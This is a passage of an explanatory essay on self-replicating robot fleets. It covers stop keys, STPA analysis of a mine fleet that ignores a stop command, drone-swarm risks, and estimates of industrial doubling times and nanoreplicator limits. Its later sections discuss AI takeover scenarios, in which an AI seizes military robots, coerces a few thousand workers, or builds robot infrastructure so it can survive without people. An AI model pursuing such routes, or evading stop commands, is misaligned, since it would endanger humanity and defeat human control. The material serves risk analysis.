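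A maker's access to its robots also depends on whether the maker can be trusted. In 2025 Makris and a colleague found a hidden remote-access service in an earlier Unitree robot dog, the Go1. They could not tell whether the company had intended it for surveillance or had just programmed carelessly, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The chair of the US House of Representatives' committee on China called it a "direct national security threat". Such a service might have helped the authorities stop the same dogs if they had gone out of control. But a government that wants to be able to stop every robot in its own country is unlikely to accept another government having that ability there.

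Recovery access has this problem in every form, because a robot can't tell a rescuer from a thief who has the rescuer's key. Extra copies of the key make it less likely that the owners will lose them all, but more likely that someone will steal one. Splitting the key can reduce both risks. Suppose five organisations each hold one share, and any three shares can authorise a command. If each share has a 10 per cent chance of being lost and a 5 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance of losing the key is about 0.9 per cent and the chance of its theft is about 0.1 per cent. With a single holder, those chances would be 10 and 5 per cent.

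That calculation assumes that the losses and thefts are independent. If all five organisations kept their shares on the same brand of server, one flaw could expose them all. Splitting the key also doesn't stop an intruder who gets into the robots without it, as Laflamme did. And three organisations have to agree before anyone can send a command, which could take too long when a worm could spread through much of a fleet overnight.

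Designers can also make a recovery key that can only stop the robots. Someone who stole it could shut down a warehouse or make every drone land, but could not steer the robots. The stop function would have to be in a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors, because a hijacker who controls the main computer could delete one that existed only in software. Tamper-resistant hardware would then help the rescuers, since the hijacker would have to open each robot to disable the circuit. However, a fleet that builds its own successors could leave the circuit out of the new robots.

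## How do separate capabilities combine into one hazard?

Strong security and self-copying can combine to make a fleet of robots harder to stop. Security keeps rescuers out of the robots' software, so the rescuers rely on a stop circuit in the hardware, but the fleet can build new robots without that circuit. Each of the five functions in the desert mine removes the machines' need for something from outside, and with it a way to stop them.

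| Function | Outside dependency that it removes | What people can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A factory that supplies new machines | Limit the fleet's numbers by halting deliveries |
| Energy autonomy | Charging stations, fuel or the grid | Cut off the power and wait |
| Mesh network | A central hub for messages | Silence the fleet by switching off one mast or server |
| Security | Reliance on outsiders to leave the controls alone | Take over the machines without the key |
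| Autonomous decisions | An operator who chooses the next task | Stop the work by giving no more instructions |

These losses are rarely complete. A replicator with 95 per cent closure still needs deliveries, a drone that charges from power lines needs the lines to be live, and many fleets with a mesh network still get their tasks from a central computer. Cutting off one remaining dependency may be enough to stop a fleet, provided people know about it and can act in time. People can also fence in, capture or destroy machines that have all five functions, but they have to do so faster than the fleet builds replacements.

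The functions also support each other. Suppose a fleet needs 144 robots per square kilometre to keep its network connected, and people disable enough of them to leave only 140. If the remaining robots can copy themselves, five new robots per square kilometre would reconnect the network. Solar panels would keep the relays running through a power cut, and cryptographic signatures would stop anyone from breaking up the fleet with false messages.

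### Which combinations are dangerous without the rest?

A machine with full closure would need only copying and energy autonomy to be hazardous. Water hyacinth, a floating plant from South America, has choked lakes and rivers on several continents without networking, cryptographic keys or planning. Moore's artificial plants could have done something similar. A machine with no radio can't receive a stop command, so in this respect it is as hard to control as one with perfect security. Nobody has built a self-copying machine with full closure and energy autonomy, and the combination is the hardest of these to achieve because of the materials and energy each copy needs.

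A fleet of robots hijacked by a worm can be dangerous even if the robots can't build copies of themselves or supply their own energy. The owners could switch off the chargers, but the robots would keep moving until their batteries ran down, and a heavy machine can injure someone in seconds. The harm would probably be brief, and the number of robots in the fleet would limit it.

Weapons can be hazardous with even fewer of these functions. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (c. 2018), Alexey Turchin compares a lost autonomous drone to a landmine, which can kill civilians for decades after a war. Unlike a mine, a drone can move and look for new targets. If it could also recharge itself, it might roam for a long time after its army had lost track of it. A single drone like this would combine energy autonomy with autonomous decision-making, without needing a network or the ability to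 copy itself.

Other combinations are fairly harmless. A mesh network with good security is a reliable private network. The FarmDroid collects its own energy and steers itself, but it works only in a field the farmer has mapped. RepRap printers can't multiply unless people assemble them. The danger of a combination depends on what the machines can do to their surroundings as well as how hard they are to stop.

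### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers usually test parts separately, but even if each of the five functions passed its tests, the fleet as a whole might not be safe. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow used two properties to explain why some systems are especially prone to accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or expected. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. A dam is tightly coupled, so operators can't isolate a failed component before it causes others to fail. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a teacher is absent, someone else can take the class, and if a dean makes a bad decision, colleagues can delay or reverse it.

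Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that had both properties. He used "normal accident" to mean an accident that such a system will sooner or later produce. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, which applies the theory to aviation, adds that he can't have meant that the two properties cause accidents by themselves, since something still has to trigger them.

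AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US patient-safety website, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has begun. A fleet that waits for a monthly shipment of chips is loosely coupled in this sense, because people have up to a month to notice a problem before the next machines appear. If the fleet makes its own chips, people lose that time. The software that lets machines reroute messages, change plans and replace lost machines adds complexity, because each of these responses can trigger another.

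Perrow's theory indicates which systems may be dangerous, but engineers also need to know what might go wrong in a particular one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control rather than of preventing breakdowns. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several examples of accidents in which every part did what its designers intended. In one, a car rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion set off the devices. None of the cars could drive off at the other end, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks arrived.

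The Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. So the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

### A stop command that makes the fleet grow

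The same kind of accident could happen at a mine. Suppose the owner has programmed a fleet of 300 machines to replace any that break down. Sixty of them work behind a hill and can communicate with the rest only through one relay machine. The owner sends a valid stop command. The relay immediately switches itself off, before passing the command on. The other 239 machines on the owner's side of the hill also stop and switch off to save power. The sixty behind the hill no longer receive signals from 240 machines, so their software counts those machines as broken, and they start to build 240 replacements.

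All the machines have gone silent, so the owner assumes they have stopped. A week later, someone notices new machines. The owner sends the command again, but the company has since changed its key. The machines behind the hill never received the new key and have installed the old one in every copy, so they all reject the command.

In this example the relay stopped when told to, the network correctly reported lost contact, the planning software kept the fleet at 300 and the security system rejected a signature it couldn't verify. An engineer who tested these parts one at a time would find no fault. STPA looks for such problems in four steps:

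1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the losses are damage to land and injury to people, and the hazard is that machines continue to build copies after the owner has ordered them to stop.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what information comes back. The owner sends commands through the mesh to each machine's software, which runs the building equipment, and the machines send back reports.
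3. Find the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out why an unsafe command might occur, or why the machines might not carry out a safe one.

For the third step, Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Each has an example at the mine.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example with the stop command |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The owner believes that every machine has stopped and doesn't repeat the command |
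| The controller gives it when it causes harm | The command shuts down a relay that other machines still need |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The relay stops before the machines behind the hill have received the command |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The stop expires after a day, and machines start building again while the owner is still investigating |

The fourth step shows that a silent machine at this mine may have stopped or may be working out of range. Leveson and Thomas warn of a common flaw in which a controller with no feedback assumes that an earlier command worked. The owner makes this mistake, and the sixty machines make a similar one when they treat silence as a breakdown. The analysis therefore requires that a relay pass on the command and wait for confirmation before it stops, that a stopped machine keep signaling that it has stopped, and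 that silence alone not trigger the building of a replacement.

Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario that the others found and many more, mostly involving software or parts that hadn't failed. They are promoting the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. STPA also can't show how likely a scenario is, so the mine example shows only that working parts can produce runaway copying, not how often they would.

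### Are five conditions too many?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that the full scenario needs too many things to be true at once. If each of the five functions has a 10 per cent chance of being present in a fleet, and the chances are independent, the probability of all five is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. But the functions may not be independent. Suppose one developer wants all of them, and once the first is present, each of the others has a 50 per cent chance. The probability is then

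0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00625

or 1 in 160, which is 625 times higher. These numbers illustrate only how much dependence matters. Nobody has measured the real probabilities.

Dependence can also make the combination less likely. A developer who has built one function may have less reason to add another. A factory on the grid, for instance, doesn't need robots that collect their own energy. If having the first function reduced the chance of each of the others to 5 per cent, the probability of all five would fall to about 1 in 1.6 million.

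Engineers have made serious mistakes by assuming that failures are independent. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would release gas and smoke once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for removing smoke, but the battery malfunction also cut power to that system, so the valves that should have directed the smoke outside didn't work. Multiplying the chance of a battery fault by the chance of a smoke system failure would have underestimated the risk of both, because the first caused the second.

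The probability also depends on how many fleets people build. If each of 100 separate projects had a 1 in 100,000 chance of combining all five functions, the chance that at least one would do so is about 0.1 per cent. At 1 in 160 each, it is about 47 per cent. A fleet with all five functions would cause a catastrophe only if it also had high closure, something went wrong with its goals or its control, and people failed to contain it. But a hijacked fleet or a lost weapon can do serious harm with only two or three of the functions, so the probability of combining all five should not be used as an estimate of the probability of harm.

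### Who would want all five?

Whether any ordinary aim requires the same combination of capabilities determines the size of the dependence. The table gives a rough assessment for four kinds of project.

| Project | Functions that the owner has good reason to want | Functions that the owner has less reason to want |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fleet | Security | Copying, energy autonomy, a mesh without a hub, decisions without central software |
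| Military swarm | Energy autonomy for long missions, mesh, security, autonomous decisions | Copying, since factories can supply the drones |
| Remote mine on Earth | Energy autonomy, mesh, security, autonomous decisions | Copying, unless it costs less than delivering new machines |
| Factory on the Moon | Copying, energy autonomy, mesh, autonomous decisions | Security against thieves, though not against hackers |

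Military projects have strong reasons to combine four of the functions. An army wants drones that can keep flying after it loses a command post and that the enemy can't take over. Turchin expects better radio jamming to push armies towards drones that make their own decisions, because a drone that can't contact its operator is otherwise useless. However, an army has little reason to make a drone carry a workshop when a factory far from the front can build drones faster and more cheaply.

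The lunar factory comes closest to needing all five functions, because sending anything from Earth is expensive, but it would be far from any farmland on Earth. Companies on Earth can usually buy machines, so a 50 per cent chance for each additional function is probably too high for most projects today. The functions still aren't independent, because the need to operate far from people is a reason to include at least three of them.

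A fleet can also acquire the functions gradually, without anyone planning the combination. A mining company might install solar panels to save on diesel, add a mesh network after a radio mast fails, tighten security after a theft, and buy planning software because it can't find enough staff. Each change makes business sense but removes one way of stopping the machines. The engineer who approves the planning software may not know that earlier engineers were relying on the human operator as a safeguard.

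### Could it happen by accident?

Freitas and Merkle call gray goo perhaps the earliest recognised danger of molecular nanotechnology. Drexler warned of it in his 1986 book because he feared that readers would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology that they would ignore the risks. His warning became famous as a story about an accident, but in a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that runaway replication could result only from deliberate and difficult engineering.

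Drexler's argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) is mainly about incentives. He explains that systems that don't copy themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things from molecules. He imagines a desktop factory no more mobile than a printer. Anyone who wanted the products would build the factory, and no one would have a reason to do the much harder work of making a replicator that could survive in the wild. Drexler thought the chief danger was what people might choose to do with powerful technology while competing for wealth and military advantage, though he didn't say that runaway replication was physically impossible.

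According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post by a member of Drexler's Foresight Institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the move away from replicators was largely political, and that people would still need them to defend against malicious ones. If he was right, an arms race could give people a reason to build replicators even without a commercial one.

Part of the 2004 argument also applies to robots of ordinary size. A software error will not make a shelf-stocking humanoid start smelting metal, just as it will not make a desktop factory start consuming leaves, because high closure takes years of deliberate work. But Phoenix and Drexler's argument about incentives is weaker for a robot industry, because some people openly want to build one that expands itself. NASA's participants wanted it for the Moon, and Børnich predicts it for Earth. People would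 then build in the ability to copy on purpose, but could still lose control by accident, as at the desert mine. The argument is therefore good evidence that replicators won't appear by chance, but it does little to rule out a useful replicator that its owners can no longer stop.

### Deliberate use in war

Someone who wanted to cause mass destruction with robots could let ordinary factories make them. Turchin's analysis doesn't require drones that copy themselves, although he mentions that a large robot factory could help to build more factories. He asks what would have to be true for drone swarms to threaten humanity as a whole, and he turns the usual objections into conditions:

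- Drones would have to become extremely cheap, costing less than $10 each and perhaps less than $1.
- They would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps with the help of larger carriers.
- Defences would have to lag behind them.
- Superintelligent AI would have to arrive at least several years later than small, capable robot brains, or it would be the greater concern.
- A severe conflict or arms race, a cyberattack or a mistaken order would have to lead to the use of huge swarms against civilians.

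Turchin puts the risk of human extinction from drone swarms at about 1 per cent. He gives no calculation or time period for it, so the figure is best read as "unlikely, but not negligible". He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a wider catastrophe, such as a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons. Survivors of one weapon might then die from another, or civilisation might lose technologies it couldn't rebuild.

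Turchin compares drone armies to nuclear arsenals. Each side in the Cold War expected to lose much of its arsenal in a first strike, so it built far more weapons than it otherwise needed. Turchin estimates that the Soviet arsenal was about 100 times larger than necessary to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States. If governments built drone armies on the same reasoning, the surplus drones could be launched by accident or hijacked. He argues that once such an army existed, even a very simple program could turn it against people in general, so an attacker or a malfunctioning AI would need much less intelligence.

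He also thought that advances in manufacturing could make tens of billions of small military drones possible in the 2020s. The war in Ukraine supports his concern about jamming and cheap drones, but not yet his concern about enormous swarms, because coordinated drones there still fly in small groups. Deliberate use still requires less new technology than other routes, because people can supply the factories, the electricity and the plan. Its dependence on people also leaves more ways to intervene before an attack, since an army needs budgets, suppliers and soldiers who cooperate. After a launch, the features that protect the drones from the enemy could also prevent their own side from recalling them.

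Turchin suggests that the route through war could lead to a second one. A moderately capable AI acting against people might not have time to invent its own weapons, so it might take over existing military robots.

### Would an AI need its own robots?

Robots that an AI took from an army would still need spare parts, and the AI would need electricity and working computers. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, argues that an AI could not get rid of people and survive unless it had robots that could run power plants and factories and build more robots. Without robots, it could perhaps rule people by forcing them to work, or destroy them and itself together.

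According to the essay, this need gives people some protection. Ordinary mines and factories are visible, so people could attack them before the AI had finished building. Until then, the AI would depend on a few data centres that a power cut or sabotage could disable. This is why many accounts of AI takeover involve nanotechnology, which an AI might develop quickly and in secret. If neither nanotechnology nor extreme superintelligence were possible, the essay suggests, an AI would have to build an industry about as large as the world economy, probably using humanoid robots to operate machinery designed for people. The essay suggests that this might take about a year, with chip plants as the main difficulty, but gives no calculation for this estimate.

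Visibility would offer much less protection if people built the industry themselves. Robot makers and chip companies are expanding openly, for paying customers, and nobody would attack a factory just because it was highly automated. The essay mentions this possibility of a takeover in a world already full of robots. An AI would then need to gain control of a construction project that people had already approved, rather than hide one of its own.

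In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and Timothy B. Lee, an AI and robotics journalist, debate how soon that could happen. They discuss self-sufficient AI, which could keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

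Cotra and Lee disagree first about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, which is improving quickly as developers train AI on physical tasks. Lee gives more weight to their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal small injuries. A robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week would not be worth using, however good its software was. Lee also points to Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed ready to spread everywhere when he reported on them. Six years later, the company had grown a great deal, but most places still didn't have its robots.

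Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids this year, a figure Cotra uses, and double their output every year. They would have made about 10 million robots after ten years, more than 100 million after 14 and more than a billion after 17. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, so this rate would be compatible with her forecast. Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion robots, and expects that to take 10 to 20 years from a working prototype. At the assumed rate, the difference between their targets would account for less than ten years of their disagreement. Most of the disagreement comes from Lee's view that no suitable prototype exists and that the doubling has therefore not really begun.

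Durability matters as much as output. In the tenth year of doubling, the factories would make about 5 million robots. If each lasted only a week, about 100,000 would be working at any one time, and the industry would spend most of its effort replacing them.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the chip plants. His reason is that thousands of workers know how to deal with the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, since chip production is already struggling to meet demand. She also expects future AI to be better at learning an unfamiliar job by trial and error. Lee is less sure that automating the remaining jobs would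 be profitable, because he assumes that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix what goes wrong.

Profit affects every part of the chain. Lee expects companies to use specialised machines for 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest, since a worker who carries parts to a fixed robot arm may cost less than a humanoid. If he is right, companies could automate a great deal without ever producing a self-sufficient industry. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks, much as language models learned many kinds of office work around the same time. She also thinks very capable AI might avoid the problem by inventing small biological or semi-biological machines, but Lee doubts this would happen quickly.

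AI systems also depend on human labour, which people could withdraw by refusing to work. Cotra guesses that today's systems depend on tens of millions of workers, and Lee agrees. Cotra can imagine that number falling to thousands while millions of robots do the rest. Lee can't, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

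An AI might not have to end its dependence on people completely. Cotra says that if it needed only a few thousand or a few hundred people, it might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers. They might not need special skills, since the AI could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks such an arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse. Cotra wants researchers to map every stage of AI production, from power plants to chip plants, and track how many people each stage still needs.

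## How fast could self-replicating machines multiply, and what would limit them?

A thousand machines that double in number every year become about a million in ten years (1,000 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024,000), provided that none of them wears out and nobody destroys any. A simple equation takes the losses into account:

dN/dt = (b − d)N

The number of machines, N, changes at the rate dN/dt = (b − d)N. The copying rate, b, is the number of new machines that each existing machine adds per year. The removal rate, d, is the share of machines that fail or that people disable each year. If b is greater than d, the population doubles every 0.69/(b − d) years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. If d is greater, the population shrinks.

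If no machines are lost and the population doubles every year, b is 0.69. Each machine makes less than one copy a year on average, but the population still doubles because the new machines also make copies. Growth stops when d also reaches 0.69, the rate at which half of the machines running at the start of a year are gone by the end. The table shows what happens to 1,000 machines at other rates.

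| Share of the machines removed within a year | Machines after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | About 1,024,000 |
| 10% | About 357,000 |
| 25% | About 58,000 |
| 40% | About 6,200 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 60% | About 110 |

Slow removal is far better than none, but it doesn't stop the growth. Stopping it requires removing a fixed share of the population each year, so delay increases the number of machines to remove. Holding 1,000 machines steady means removing about 690 a year. After five years without any removal, there would be 32,000 machines, and holding them steady would mean removing about 22,000 a year. People would also have to remove every machine. If they stopped with 110 left, the population would be back to 1,000 in just over three years.

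### Growth at the edge

The equation assumes that every machine can find the material, energy and space for another copy. In a crowded fleet, only the machines at the edge can. Suppose the 1,000 machines fill a circle of desert with a radius of 5.6 kilometres, at a maximum density of ten per square kilometre. The edge would have to move outwards by 2.3 kilometres to double the fleet in the first year, and by 53 kilometres to double it in the tenth. If the machines can advance only 2.3 kilometres a year, there will be about 26,000 of them after ten years instead of a million.

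When the edge of the occupied area moves outward at a constant speed, the area grows roughly with the square of the time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. A circle that has grown from a point for ten years needs about four more years to double its area, and one that has grown for twenty years needs about eight.

Transport removes this limit. A lorry that carries a few machines to fresh ground starts a new circle, and railways and ships can bring ore to machines that have used up the ore around them. An industry with good transport can keep growing exponentially long after a fleet on foot would have slowed down. People could slow a fleet by blocking its transport, even if they couldn't destroy the machines.

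### How fast could a whole industry copy itself?

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that fully automated factories could double in number in about a year using today's physical technology. They doubt that a single robot will be able to copy itself, and instead expect a large set of factories to replicate together, each making parts for the others' machines.

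Davidson and Hadshar's first method compares what factories produce with what their buildings and equipment are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers used buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion to add $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value had gone into new buildings and equipment, it would have taken about two years to match the existing stock. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the estimate to a year or less, mainly because they judge that highly capable AI, which doesn't exist yet, could make the same equipment two to four times as productive.

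The second method asks how soon a humanoid robot could earn the cost of another:

1. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as the best workers, could do six times as much, worth $240,000.
2. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for a copy in five months.
3. But that price assumes that the maker can use existing factories. Doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building new factories within weeks, at a much higher cost.

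Including the factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method. They call the whole note rough, and their appendix concludes more cautiously that the first doublings would probably take a few years rather than months or decades.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. Other tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. In an economy that put everything into growth, the output of each industry would have three uses:

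output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment

The faster the economy grows, the more new equipment every industry needs. The maximum growth rate is the highest at which the industries can still supply one another. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, worked out how to calculate this rate.

Binder estimates a doubling time of about one year. The table adds results from the first three parts of his technical series on the same model, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*.

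| Assumptions | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All output goes into growth | About 1 year | Binder |
| The same, without fossil fuels | Nearer 2 years | Binder |
| Half of output goes into growth and half to people | 20 months | Binder |
| All output goes into growth, with building delays and costlier mining, at the pace of a national emergency | 1.2 years | *Part 1* |
| The same, with every plant running 168 hours a week | 9 months | *Part 1* |
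| Production methods redesigned for robots | 4 to 8 months | *Part 3* |
| First doubling of energy output, starting from today's economy | About 4 years | *Part 2* |

The first doubling is slow because today's economy mostly produces consumer goods and services and too few machines that make other machines. Power stations take the longest to expand. The second doubling takes about half as long as the first, and later ones approach the maximum rate.

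Building delays matter more as growth gets faster. *Part 3* explains why with a simplified economy in which new equipment starts working only after a delay of L years:

g = a × e^(−gL)

Here a is the growth rate without a delay, and g is the actual rate. If a is 0.8 per year, the economy doubles in about 10 months without a delay, 17 months with a one-year delay and 22 months with a two-year delay. Making the equipment twice as productive would cut the doubling time from 10 months to 5 without a delay, but only from 22 months to about 15 with a two-year delay. So better AI can't speed up growth much unless it also speeds up construction.

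Shortages of raw materials could make mining much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy very much, because mining is only about 1 per cent of US output. Oil is the exception. *Part 1* calculates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Copper would become a problem later. By the time the economy was ten times as large, miners would be working ore with about 0.15 per cent copper. Below about 0.1 per cent, the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it would take at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the wires and motors would be bulkier.

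### What the one-year estimates assume

The two studies are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and both studies use US government figures for output and equipment. Both also assume that machines can already do all the work, the point on which Cotra and Lee disagree most.

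Binder argues that if machines could do all but one task in twenty, workers could move from the automated jobs into the remaining ones, and the economy could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good argument if people want the growth. In a runaway scenario, they might refuse to do the remaining 5 per cent of the work, which could bring the automated work to a halt too.

The estimates also describe whole economies, with mines, ports, power stations and hundreds of kinds of factory operating openly. They don't cover a small group of machines in hiding, which would have to make or steal everything those industries supply. Limited energy alone could delay each copy by months or years. If the group depended on a fixed supply of stolen chips, it wouldn't grow exponentially.

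Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up with experience. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled, and that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. They base this limit on fruit flies, which can double in number within days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. Both have brains that control fairly complicated behaviour. But animals eat food that other organisms have made, while an industry has to produce its own energy.

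*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* points out that a solar-powered economy can grow only as fast as its panels generate the energy used to make them. If a panel takes a year to do that, as silicon panels very roughly do today, the economy would need about eight months to double, even if it used all its power to make more panels. Doubling in days would require panels that generated that energy in days, or a different source of power.

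### Gearboxes, factories and chips

Today's robot industry is far from the economies in these models. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a very low base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

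The scarcest parts were precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid in the study needs six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second each year, so either would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. This assumes robot makers could buy the entire supply, although other machines need reducers too. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many.

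Going from 16,000 to the ceiling of 500,000 takes five doublings, or two and a half years at manufacturers' recent pace. Denain and Rivière expect the ceiling to rise. Reducers don't need clean rooms like those in chip plants, and current plans should at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. With a sudden surge in demand, they think output could grow ten- to thirty-fold.

Building new factories also takes time. In China, a well-funded company can build one in six to nine months, though most factories there take 10 to 12. In most Western countries, it takes two years or more. Converting a car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories as large as Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

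Denain and Rivière looked at past emergencies to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up robot production. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with government money. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well.

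These forecasts cover an earlier stage than Binder's, so they don't contradict it. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly set aside robots building robots. *Part 2* compares their forecasts with Binder's and finds them broadly similar for the first few years. That gives some support to Binder's starting point, but none to the decade after it. The number of humanoids can double every six months for now because they use a tiny share of the world's metal, power and factory space. Once they need a large share, they can't multiply much faster than the industries that supply them.

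Chips could become a tighter limit than gearboxes. In the online discussion of *Part 1*, one reader argued that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year would be very hard, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to build. The shortage might come only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could expand chip production well ahead of demand. But he said that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that his data grouped chips with other products, which might hide a bottleneck. Another reader suggested that production of older types of chip would be much easier to scale up.

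How fast self-replicating robots could multiply depends partly on how much computing each one needs. *Part 1* uses an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a quadrillion operations per second is probably enough to match a human brain. At that rate, one server with eight advanced chips could run about 30 robots around the clock, and a million robots would need about 33,000 servers. But the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, a million robots would need more than 3 million servers, and the supply of chips would probably limit production long before the supply of gearboxes did.

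### Microscopic replicators

Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area per kilogram for taking in material. An engineer who commented on *Part 3* estimated that a machine shop at one-fifth normal size could double in about five weeks, although ovens and electric motors would not speed up as much as other equipment.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly nanoscale replicators that consume living matter for both carbon and energy could convert the whole biosphere into copies of themselves and waste. Nobody knows how to build such a replicator, so all of his figures are calculations about a hypothetical design.

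Freitas assumed that the simplest self-replicating machine would have about 70 million atoms and two tiny arms, each placing a million atoms per second. He put its minimum copying time at about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) argues that physical constants can be used to estimate the minimum doubling time for chemical replicators in general, which would mean that no design could make them copy arbitrarily fast.

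At 100 seconds per copy, one replicator could in theory convert the biosphere into more replicators in about two hours. This assumes that the replicators are always spread evenly through their food, never overheat and never run short of an element. It also assumes that each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is ready. If a copy had to be complete before it could help build others, the same growth would take about 109 doublings, or three hours. Stopping this growth by force would mean destroying half of the replicators every 100 seconds.

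The assumption that replicators are evenly spread fails first, because replicators released in one place would have to travel. Freitas assumed a maximum speed of 10 metres per second, a typical wind speed, so crossing the world would take about 30 days. This limit protects people much better against an accident in one laboratory than against an attack. Replicators released at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cover the Earth in six hours, and those released at a million sites could do so in 40 minutes.

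Shortages of some elements would slow copying. Sulphur made up as much as 8 per cent of the weight of the designs Freitas examined, but it makes up only about 0.2 per cent of living things. A replicator might therefore take up to 41 times as long to collect enough, which would increase the copying time from two hours to three and a half days. A design with less sulphur would avoid most of this delay.

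Freitas also considered airborne replicators that ran on sunlight and took their carbon from the air. They would eventually shade one another, and once they blocked all the sunlight, their total output would stop growing. With a copying time of about 46 minutes, a single replicator's descendants could darken the sky in two days, with three and a half hours between blocking 1 per cent of the light and blocking all of it. Using up the rest of the carbon in the air would take another 72 days.

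### The heat limit

Replicators that ate living matter would give off heat, which Freitas thought would slow them more than anything else. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, so a given temperature rise corresponds to a certain amount of extra power. In his simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, about 10,000 terawatts would warm the surface by roughly 4°C. He assumed that replicators would release 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. To stay within 4°C of warming, they would need about 20 months. Faster replication would warm the surface more, by 19°C if the last doubling took about four months. Freitas's proposals for detecting replicators rely partly on this heat.

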